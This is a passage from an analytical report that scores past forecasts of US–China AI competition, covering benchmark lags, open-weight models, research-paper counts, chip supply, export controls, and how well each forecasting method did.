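With a gap of 39 points, voters would prefer the Chinese model's answer about 44 percent of the time. But most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, which many models can answer well. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the harder tests but ranked only seventh on Arena.

### How many months behind

Rankings show who is ahead but not how long it would take to catch up. A lag in months measures that time as the age of the American model that the best Chinese one can match. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 with an Epoch score of 145, slightly below the 147 of OpenAI's o3, which came out that April. It was therefore about seven months behind, which is also the average lag that Epoch AI found since 2023, within a range of four to 14 months.

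CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. It treated AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the probability of solving a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek's model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old.

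Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent on a well-known science test, against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against 60. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, and when every good model scores about 90 percent, the test can't show much difference between them. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to win, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. It also reported that the Chinese model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

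Other estimates of the lag in 2026 are shorter. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading open models, including DeepSeek's, four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on tasks that take many steps. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

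### Open models, customers and factories

China clearly leads in open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned numbers so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. In 2020 the strongest open language models were American. In 2022 Meta and Tsinghua University in Beijing each had a large open model, and neither was clearly ahead. By the end of 2025 Alibaba's best open model scored 145 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's scored 140. In April 2026 the top three open models were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

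This lead is real, but the strongest American companies have mostly chosen not to compete for it. It is also weak evidence of who has the most capable AI. In October the best downloadable open models scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, below the 36 of Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. These did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

Use is harder to measure, partly because nobody has to report running a downloaded model. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed American developers in adoption, although its products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Revenue is a poor guide to use because a company can give away a model that millions of people use and earn nothing from most of them. The 1.2 trillion yuan figure is also a poor guide because it covers thousands of companies, most of which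 do not make frontier models.

Deployment in industry may be China's best claim to leadership after open models. More than 30 percent of its larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua. "Using AI" could mean anything from one chatbot subscription to a fully automated production line, so a comparison with the United States would need a survey of American manufacturers of similar size that used the same definition. China also leads in industrial robots, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's AI Index. But China was the biggest buyer of industrial robots years before the 2017 plan, and many robots repeat fixed movements with little AI.

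### The case that China caught up

The best evidence for China comes from the summer of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of building web pages. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, overall and cost 40 percent less. In the results that Moonshot itself published for 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

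Several organisations had also measured a small and shrinking gap. Stanford put it at 2.7 percent in its 2026 index, according to Caixin. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at about 3 percent on 9 October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

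China's strength is also spread more widely. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one fails, others can take its place. The Chinese companies have also come this close with far less money. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

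But the small percentages depended on which tests were used. Artificial Analysis changed its index less than three weeks after the China Daily article. On the old version, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, a gap of 21 percent of the leader's score, which grew to 28 percent by December. The index therefore showed near parity in September and a clear American lead in November.

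The new index is probably the better measure. Its tests are harder, and 60 percent of it relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see. On tasks from scientific research, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, but Kimi came first on one of the nine tests, which involves working in a computer's command line. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur with no obvious reason to favor American companies, thinks the change was reasonable because long, difficult tasks now matter more than answering questions.

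Government testers had already found a large gap in hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, on average the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Both tests covered only hacking, and the first gives a rather uncertain estimate of Kimi K3's ability, but together they make it hard to believe that the American lead had disappeared.

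Near parity in July 2026 would not meet either of the dates that people attribute to Schmidt. It would be more than five years late for the claim about 2020, and the claim about 2025 was that China would be better than the US. That claim could still succeed under the 30 percent rule for timing, which would give China until about the middle of 2028.

### Why it is easier to catch up than to overtake

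Part of China's progress may have come from distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic said teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Qi notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed the details and that nobody knows how much the practice helped. He also credits them with real inventions, especially ways to train and run models cheaply.

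If distillation mattered, it would help explain why Chinese companies got close so often without taking the lead. When an American model improves, imitators can train on its better outputs, so the gap tends to stay within months. But they need ideas of their own to surpass it. American companies are now trying to block distillation, and they increasingly use their own models to speed up research on the next ones. Qi thinks the gap could therefore grow, though he stresses that there isn't enough evidence yet to say it will.

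### The scores

The claim that China would be ahead of the United States by the end of 2025 scores differently depending on what "ahead" means. The claim that China would be level with the United States by 2020 scores 0 for frontier models.

| Meaning of "ahead" | End of 2020 | November 2022 | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model | US | US | US | US | 0 |
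| Months of lag | China most of a year behind | China over a year behind | China about seven months behind | China roughly four to nine months behind | 0 |
| Best open-weight model | US | No clear leader | China | China | 1 |
| Use of models | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | US | No usable evidence | 0 |
| Revenue from models | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | Cannot be scored |
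| Deployment in industry | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | No usable evidence | Cannot be scored |

Schmidt's forecast that the American lead would last five years gets full marks. His remark about being level by then cannot be scored because he said "possibly"; without that word it would score 0. Scored on the misquotation, he would instead have two failures and a claim about 2030. The rows that give his summary of the plan should therefore not count towards his record, but they do count against anyone who repeated the dates as a forecast.

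The State Council's goals were not forecasts either, and officials had considerable power over whether some of them were met, partly because they could decide how to measure the AI industry. The table scores the goals as if they were predictions.

| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, November 2017, own view | The US will still lead China in AI | November 2022 | 1 | Input counting |
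| Schmidt, November 2017, own view | China will possibly be level with the US | November 2022 | Cannot be scored (too vague) | Input counting |
| Schmidt's summary of the plan, misquoted as his forecast | China will have caught up with the US (best frontier model) | December 2020 | 0 | Target repeating |
| Same summary | China will be better than the US (best frontier model) | December 2025 | 0 | Target repeating |
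| Same summary | China will dominate the AI industries | December 2030 | Not yet due | Target repeating |
| State Council, July 2017, read as a forecast | China will be in step with advanced levels | December 2020 | Cannot be scored (too vague) | Target repeating |
| Same plan | The core AI industry will exceed 150 billion yuan | December 2020 | Cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | Target repeating |
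| Same plan | Some Chinese AI technologies will lead the world | December 2025 | Cannot be scored (already true when made) | Target repeating |
| Same plan | The core AI industry will exceed 400 billion yuan | December 2025 | 1 | Target repeating |
| Same plan | The core AI industry will exceed 1 trillion yuan | December 2030 | Not yet due | Target repeating |
| Same plan | China will be the world's main centre of AI innovation | December 2030 | Not yet due | Target repeating |

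## Forecasts of the US-China balance from data, talent, research papers and chips

Schmidt took his dates from a government plan, which set goals without showing that China could meet them. Other forecasters started from the data, skilled people, research and chips that AI developers need. They mostly agreed on how much of each the two countries had but disagreed about which mattered most, which led them to opposite forecasts.

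### Kai-Fu Lee's four splits

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing who had run Google's Chinese business, made the best-known case for China in his book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018. He thought that researchers had already made the big discoveries in deep learning, and that in the "Age of Implementation" that followed, companies needed competent engineers and a lot of data more than they needed geniuses. According to a review in Fortune (2018), he also argued that China's more than 800 million internet users did more of their shopping and paying by phone than Americans did and so left richer data, and that its start-ups competed fiercely and had state support. Lee also invested in Chinese AI companies, so he gained if other investors believed him.

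He divided AI into four kinds and estimated each country's share of each kind, both at the time and five years later. *The Four Waves Of AI* (Brown, 2021) repeats most of the figures.

| Kind of AI | Typical uses | China–US in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos and products | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business AI | Approving loans, reading medical scans | 10–90 | 30–70 |
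| Perception AI | Recognising faces and voices | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous AI | Driving cars, flying drones | 10–90 | 50–50 |

These numbers have no unit. A 60–40 split could refer to revenue, users or software quality, so a scorer can test only who was ahead in September 2023 and whether the gap was large or small.

Lee was half right about internet AI. The Chinese company ByteDance built TikTok around a recommendation system so effective that Instagram and YouTube copied the app's format, but American companies still led in search and online advertising, which also depend on learning from clicks.

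He was right that the United States would keep a clear lead in business AI. He told McKinsey in an interview that most Chinese companies had not yet digitised or organised their data, and he expected the American lead to last "probably for five years or longer". There is less evidence that China narrowed the gap as he predicted. Ding later found in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies and were short of skilled workers.

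China did lead in perception AI, at least in how widely it was used. Its companies were the biggest makers of surveillance cameras, and its shoppers could pay using face recognition. It is unclear whether the lead was as large as four to one. In autonomous AI the countries were fairly close by 2023. Baidu began charging for rides in driverless cars in August 2022, and a year later Waymo and its rival Cruise won permission to charge for them throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise lost its permit in October 2023 after an accident. China was well ahead in small civilian drones, mainly because of one company, DJI.

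Lee's four scores average about 0.7, which is good, but none of his four kinds of AI covered chatbots. According to Fortune's explanation of his scheme, internet AI learns from people who label data without noticing when they choose whether to buy or click, whereas a large language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. ChatGPT came out ten months before Lee's deadline, and in 2023 he founded a company, 01.AI, to build language models.

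### How Jeffrey Ding's index works

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, reached nearly the opposite conclusion six months before Lee's book came out. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (March 2018), he combined four inputs into an "AI Potential Index". A score of 100 would mean one country controlled all of the world's AI.

To calculate the index, Ding took one to three measures of each input, expressed each measure as a share of the world total, and averaged them. In research, for example, China had 13.1 percent of AI experts and 20.5 percent of the presentations at a leading conference, for an average of 16.8 percent. He then averaged the results for the four inputs, weighting them equally.

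| Input | What Ding measured | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of FPGAs, a kind of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; conference presentations | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in 2012–16; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

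Ding called this a rough guess, and the useful part is that readers can change the weights. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, thought data was the "primary means of production" and would outweigh everything else. Suppose data counts w times as much as each of the other inputs. The countries are then level when

20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6

where 48.5 and 124.6 are the sums of the other three inputs. This gives w ≈ 5.2. Ding reported only that data would have to be "over four times" as important, so his own figures are slightly worse for China than he let on. Someone who agreed with Lee and Lu about data had to believe that it mattered more than hardware, research and companies put together.

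Some of the measures were poor. China's share of the world's start-up funding jumped from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, and Ding used only the later year. Without that measure, China's index falls from 17 to 14, while the American one stays at 33. Funding for FPGA makers also turned out to be a poor measure of AI hardware, because developers mostly train models on graphics processors (GPUs). Ding knew this, and noted that four of the top ten American chip companies specialised in GPUs and none of the Chinese ones did.

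Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* treated the index as a measure of quality, but a country with half the inputs might be three months behind or ten years behind. Such indexes also depend heavily on what they include. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford University's country index, gives the United States 70 points and China 40 for 2023, a ratio close to Ding's. Yet the Stanford index puts China ahead until 2018, the year Ding put it at half the American level.

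### An extrapolation that came true

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle published a forecast in March 2019 that is much easier to check. Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, examined more than two million papers. They ranked each year's papers by how often other researchers had cited them and counted how many of the top 50, 10 and 1 percent came from each country. They then fitted straight lines to the last five years and extended them to predict when China would pass the United States: 2019 for the top 50 percent, 2020 for the top 10 percent and 2025 for the top 1 percent.

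For two straight lines, the crossing point is

crossing year = 2018 + (US share − Chinese share in 2018) ÷ points by which the gap closes each year

Among the top 10 percent of papers, the United States had 29 percent in 2018 and China had 26.5 percent, a gap of 2.5 points. For China to catch up by early 2020, the gap would have had to close by about 1.25 points a year. At only half a point a year, China would have caught up in 2023.

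The last point on each line was also the least reliable, because Cady and Etzioni used a snapshot of the data from 21 February 2019, when papers from the previous December had had only weeks to attract citations. Their method of identifying countries was crude too. It counted any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American, including Alibaba, although few Chinese papers came from such addresses.

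The forecast of 2020 was nevertheless very accurate, since China passed the United States in 2019 or 2020, depending on the measure. A similar count by the newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, using a different database, found that China passed the United States in the top 10 percent in 2019 and had about 70 percent more such papers by 2021. Stanford's AI Index found that China passed the United States in citations of AI journal papers in 2020, with 20.7 percent of the world total to 19.8 percent. China had almost certainly passed the United States in the top 50 percent by 2020 as well, since it did better in the less selective groups.

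The forecast for the top 1 percent is harder to judge because papers from 2025 are still collecting citations. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) shows that the United States still led among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023, with 50 to China's 34. But the top 1 percent is a much larger group, equal to 1,430 of the 143,000 papers published in 2018, so China could lead there while trailing in the top 100.

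### Why better papers did not mean better models

Journalists read too much into the extrapolation. TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research* (2019) treated it as evidence that China was on track to match American expertise by 2020. Even Lee was more cautious, saying "the time horizon is farther out". Chinese researchers met the forecast for papers almost on schedule, but American companies had the best frontier models throughout.

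One reason is that anyone can use a published idea. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing invented the residual network, a way to train much deeper networks than before. Their paper became one of the most cited in the field, and American developers used the method as freely as Chinese ones. (Cady and Etzioni noticed that this laboratory was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions and suspected a fault in the data.) In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Chinese companies build on it today. A country's share of papers is therefore some evidence of where ideas come from, but much weaker evidence of who can turn them into products.

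Citation counts also weight a paper on crop diseases the same as one on language models. China led in journals, but AI researchers tend to present their most important work at conferences. In 2020, according to Stanford's AI Index, American papers received about 40 percent of conference citations and Chinese papers about 12 percent. Then the leading companies began to publish less. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model when it released it in March 2023, so some of the most valuable research no longer appeared in any count.

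Patents are an even worse guide. China granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023, but *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lists 61 notable American models that year and 15 Chinese ones. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports that Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of their patents abroad.

### Where researchers work and where investors put their money

Ding counted about 78,700 AI researchers in the United States and 39,200 in China. Nearly half of those in the United States had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of those in China. The balance has since moved towards China. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked authors at a leading AI conference, found that the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. But among the top 2 percent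 of researchers, 57 percent still worked in the United States in 2022 and 12 percent worked in China.

Someone who extrapolated from the broader group would have expected Chinese models to catch up sooner than they did. That person may have overlooked why Chinese researchers move to American companies. Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026) that they move partly for the pay and partly because they can use far more computing power there. If so, talent is not an independent input, because researchers go where the chips and money are.

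Private AI investment shifted in favor of the United States, unlike research papers. American companies received $67 billion in 2023 and Chinese ones $7.8 billion, a ratio of about nine to one. By 2025 the figures were $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion, or 23 to one, according to China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. These figures leave out China's government funds, so the true ratio is lower. But a forecaster who had extrapolated from start-up funding in 2017, when China briefly received more than the United States, would have been badly wrong. The funding figures showed one very large jump rather than the five years of fairly steady change that Cady and Etzioni extrapolated from.

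### How language models made computing power decisive

In March 2018, the same month as Ding's report, Tim Hwang, a technology-policy researcher who had worked at Google, published *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. He complained that people who wrote about AI's effects on society mentioned faster chips but didn't discuss them further. Hwang examined how chip designs, training methods and the supply chain might each shape what AI could do and who could build it. Chips came to be the most important input, but he wrote only about what might happen and gave no date for either country to lead, so there is no prediction to score.

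Data mattered for Lee's purposes because recommendation systems and lenders need information about their own customers. A language model's developers can start with text from the public internet, much of it in English. Records of what hundreds of millions of people bought on their phones are of little help in teaching a model to write a program. The developers need enormous computing power instead, and a common approximation is

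training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power together. This gave companies a reason to spend billions of dollars on chips, and American companies had both the billions and the chips.

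Ding hinted at this change in his report. He noted that future AI might need less ready-made data, for example if robots learned in simulations, and credited the point to Helen Toner, a fellow researcher. The conclusion was correct, because China's particular advantage in data lost much of its value, but the reasoning doesn't fit language models, which need a huge amount of text.

### What happened to China's supply of chips

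On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. It has changed the rules several times since. Chinese companies have had to rely on weaker chips that Nvidia could still sell them, smuggled chips, and chips from domestic producers, mainly Huawei.

Huawei has not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 percent as much. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Chinese factories make little of it, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign-made memory.

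Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power. Even the highest figure would raise that total by only about half, far too little to close the gap with the United States.

The largest data centres show the difference too. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's biggest, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite pictures to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that it held about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older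 ones. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The 90 percent range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one, compared with fourteen to one for the two sites. The seven-to-one ratio is, by coincidence, close to the eight to one from Ding's hardware measures in 2018.

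By contrast, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, puts China ahead, with 39 percent of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" to the United States' 31 percent, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*. The institute may be counting many older or weaker chips, or capacity that companies have announced but hardly use. The American figures are more convincing because they fit the evidence on chip sales and production. They also fit what Chinese developers say, such as Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

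If computing power were all that mattered, though, China would be much further behind than several months. The gap is smaller partly because matching older frontier models takes relatively little computing power. If every chip at Horinger worked together at 40 percent of its rated speed, the site could repeat GPT-3's training in under three hours. Chinese developers have also become very good at getting more out of each chip. A forecaster who relied on chips alone would therefore have been right about who leads but would have greatly overestimated the lead.

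### Could anyone have foreseen the export controls?

China's weakness in chips was public knowledge by the spring of 2018. Ding reported that Chinese factories supplied less than 13 percent of the chips the country needed, and he called hardware a potential bottleneck. Ding also wrote that American and European officials were scrutinizing China's purchases of foreign technology more closely. He thought that catching up "may take a long time, if it happens at all".

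The American government had also shown it was willing to use this weakness. In 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer. In April 2018, a month after Ding's report and five months before Lee's book, it banned American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks.

However, President Trump lifted the ZTE ban that summer as part of a deal, which suggested that such bans could be traded away in negotiations. American chip companies earned a great deal in China and lobbied to keep doing so. Lasting controls would also need help from the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential machines for chip factories. A sensible forecaster in 2018 could have given broad controls a reasonable chance within ten years, but had no good basis for naming 2022. It would have been safer to predict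 that China would be short of advanced chips for years if the United States cut off the supply.

The export controls cannot explain how the United States got ahead, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before they began. They did make it harder for China to catch up. Whether to keep them is a political choice. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) forecasts that the United States will lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years, but this depends on the controls and on whether American companies can find enough electricity.

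### Elsa Kania on military use

For *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report of November 2017, Elsa Kania read what Chinese military scholars and officers had published in Chinese about AI. According to Ding's summary, she concluded that the Chinese armed forces saw AI as a "trump card" that could revolutionise warfare, but that their thinking had not yet settled.

This method is good for finding out what an army wants, and later documents supported Kania's reading. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the Communist Party made "intelligentised" forces an official aim the following year. But the method predicts an army's future capabilities poorly, partly because China's most sensitive programmes are secret. Ding also pointed out that much of the Chinese literature was abstract and discussed American research projects, so Kania's sources were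 partly reacting to the Pentagon's plans. Her central claim, that AI *could* change how China fights, is too vague to score.

### The scores

Each of Lee's forecasts except the one for internet AI loses a quarter of a mark, because he was right about who would lead or draw level but the evidence does not support the size of every shift. A stricter scorer could refuse to score them because the percentages have no unit. Ding's index described conditions at the time, and his remark about hardware is hedged with "may", so neither counts towards his record, although both still look right.

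| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, September 2018 | China will be slightly ahead in internet AI (60–40) | September 2023 | 0.5 | Input counting |
| Lee, September 2018 | The US will still be well ahead in business AI, but by less (30–70) | September 2023 | 0.75 | Input counting |
| Lee, September 2018 | China will be far ahead in perception AI (80–20) | September 2023 | 0.75 | Input counting |
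| Lee, September 2018 | China will be level in autonomous AI (50–50) | September 2023 | 0.75 | Input counting |
| Ding, March 2018 | China has about half the AI potential of the US | None | Cannot be scored (not a forecast) | Input counting |
| Ding, March 2018 | China may take a long time to catch up in AI hardware | March 2028 | Cannot be scored (too vague) | Bottleneck reasoning |
| Hwang, March 2018 | Chips and their supply chain might shape who can build AI | March 2028 | Cannot be scored (too vague) | Bottleneck reasoning |
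| Cady and Etzioni, March 2019 | China will pass the US in the most-cited 50 percent of AI papers | December 2019 | 1 | Input counting |
| Cady and Etzioni, March 2019 | China will pass the US in the most-cited 10 percent | December 2020 | 1 | Input counting |
| Cady and Etzioni, March 2019 | China will pass the US in the most-cited 1 percent | December 2025 | Cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | Input counting |
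| Kania, November 2017 | AI could transform how China's armed forces fight | November 2027 | Cannot be scored (too vague) | Incentive reasoning |

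## Which ways of reasoning scored better

Lee, Schmidt, and Cady and Etzioni all based their forecasts on counting inputs, which had the highest average score of the six ways of reasoning. Forecasts based on a bottleneck scored much lower, which is surprising given how much the shortage of advanced chips held China back.

Of the 60 claims compared, 32 have a score, 18 cannot be scored and 10 are not yet due. A claim scored on several tests counts once, at the average of its scores, ignoring any unscored parts. Work's remark about the breach counts only as an exhortation. The dates that headline writers attributed to Schmidt count as target repeating, even though the forecast wasn't his.

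| Way of reasoning | Scored claims | Mean score | Range | Cannot be scored | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input counting | 7 | 0.82 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Incentive reasoning | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost-trend reasoning | 8 | 0.69 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Target repeating | 6 | 0.54 | 0 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bottleneck reasoning | 5 | 0.35 | 0 to 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Historical analogy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
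| None given | 2 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All claims | 32 | 0.62 | 0 to 1 | 18 | 10 |

For cost-trend reasoning, the eight scores are Hammes's four, Hambling's two, Scharre's for swarms and the open letter's for readiness:

(0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 5.5 / 8 ≈ 0.69

Hammes's second 0.75 is the average of 0.5 for readiness and 1 for adoption.

### Why each way of reasoning did well or badly

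Input counting was tested on the easiest questions. Cady and Etzioni counted papers to predict papers, so they did not have to guess what the papers would lead to. The scored input-counting claims also covered only about four years on average, while most of the others covered about ten. Anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have matched Schmidt on the American lead and done about as well as Lee on business and perception AI, but would have been wrong about research papers and driverless cars. The scores also leave out journalists' use of paper counts to predict who would have the best models, which was input counting's main failure.

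Only three of the scored claims relied on reasoning about incentives. Kendall and the critics of Project Maven argued that an army would gain speed by taking people out of a decision, and armies wanted speed just as much ten years later. But a forecaster cannot tell from incentives how urgently each country will act. The open letter's signatories expected a global arms race, while the clearest race by their deadline was between two countries already at war.

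Cost trends were a good guide to whether cheap drones would work and whether armies would buy them in large numbers, but a poor one to how armies would use them and how enemies would respond. The two lowest scores in the group are for Hambling's forecast that one operator would control many drones and Hammes's forecast that autonomy would defeat jamming. The other six claims average 0.88.

Predictions that repeated an organisation's target did well when the organisation could meet the target by its own efforts. The three claims of this kind all score 1. Work's department could keep his promise about lethal decisions and buy software for its analysts, and Chinese officials could both support the AI industry and decide how to measure it. The three claims whose targets depended on others average 0.08. For example, Zeng could not make other armies buy autonomous weapons, and the Chinese government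 could not decide how good American models would be.

Bottleneck reasoning only works if the forecaster picks the right bottleneck. Scharre chose the cost of drone operators and the letter's signatories chose scarce materials, but neither factor determined the outcome. Horowitz and his colleagues chose air defences and scored 0.75 twice. The best bottleneck argument of the period, about China's chips, has no score because Ding and Hwang hedged it. If both had made unhedged predictions and received full marks, the group's average would rise from 0.35 to 0.54.

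A single scored claim is not enough to judge historical analogy. Hammes also used analogies, but he relied more on prices.

### How firm the ranking is

The next table shows the averages recalculated in five ways. The strictest definition of an autonomous weapon is the British one from 2011. No army has a weapon that meets it, so every claim that autonomous weapons would exist or spread scores 0. Kendall keeps his score because he predicted only that weapons would attack without human approval.

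| Way of reasoning | As scored | Strictest definition | Without Schmidt's dates | Unscorable claims as 0 | Forecasters weighted equally | Only full marks count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input counting | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Incentive reasoning | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Cost-trend reasoning | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Target repeating | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
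| Bottleneck reasoning | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Historical analogy | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 |

The strictest definition lowers several averages but leaves the order unchanged. Dropping the dates attributed to Schmidt, the best-known quotation with a score, changes the results much more, because it removes two scores of zero and brings target repeating almost level with input counting. Putin's line about ruling the world is even better known, but it has no score yet, so dropping it would change nothing.

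Only six of the 18 unscorable claims were too vague, and another six lacked usable evidence. Counting unscorable claims as zero seems fair when forecasters hedged to avoid being wrong, but it also penalizes forecasters for a lack of evidence, which is rarely their fault.

Input counting ranks first in every column except the last, which gives credit only to claims that were completely right. There, Lee's four scores of 0.5 and 0.75 become zeros, which puts target repeating first.

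The averages also depend on how the scorer tags each forecast's reasoning. The letter's signatories based two forecasts on the absence of a bottleneck, and another scorer might reasonably tag these as cost-trend reasoning. Cost-trend reasoning would then average 0.58 and bottleneck reasoning 0.50, and most of the gap between them would disappear.

Small groups also differ by luck. Among the 30 scored claims with a stated way of reasoning, the tags account for about 22 percent of the variation in scores. If someone shuffled the tags at random, the expected share would be

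(6 − 1) / (30 − 1) ≈ 17 percent

for six groups and 30 claims. The real tags therefore do only slightly better than random ones.

Even this comparison is too favourable, because it treats the claims as independent. Six of the scores rely at least partly on investigators' findings about one Russian drone, the V2U, and those six cover every way of reasoning except input counting. If the findings are wrong, several averages could fall together. All the input-counting claims concern the United States and China, so their high average may reflect the topic rather than the method.

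Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between groups therefore mean very little. The 0.47 gap between input counting and bottleneck reasoning is large enough to need an explanation, but easier questions and shorter deadlines could explain most of it.

### Officials, executives and researchers

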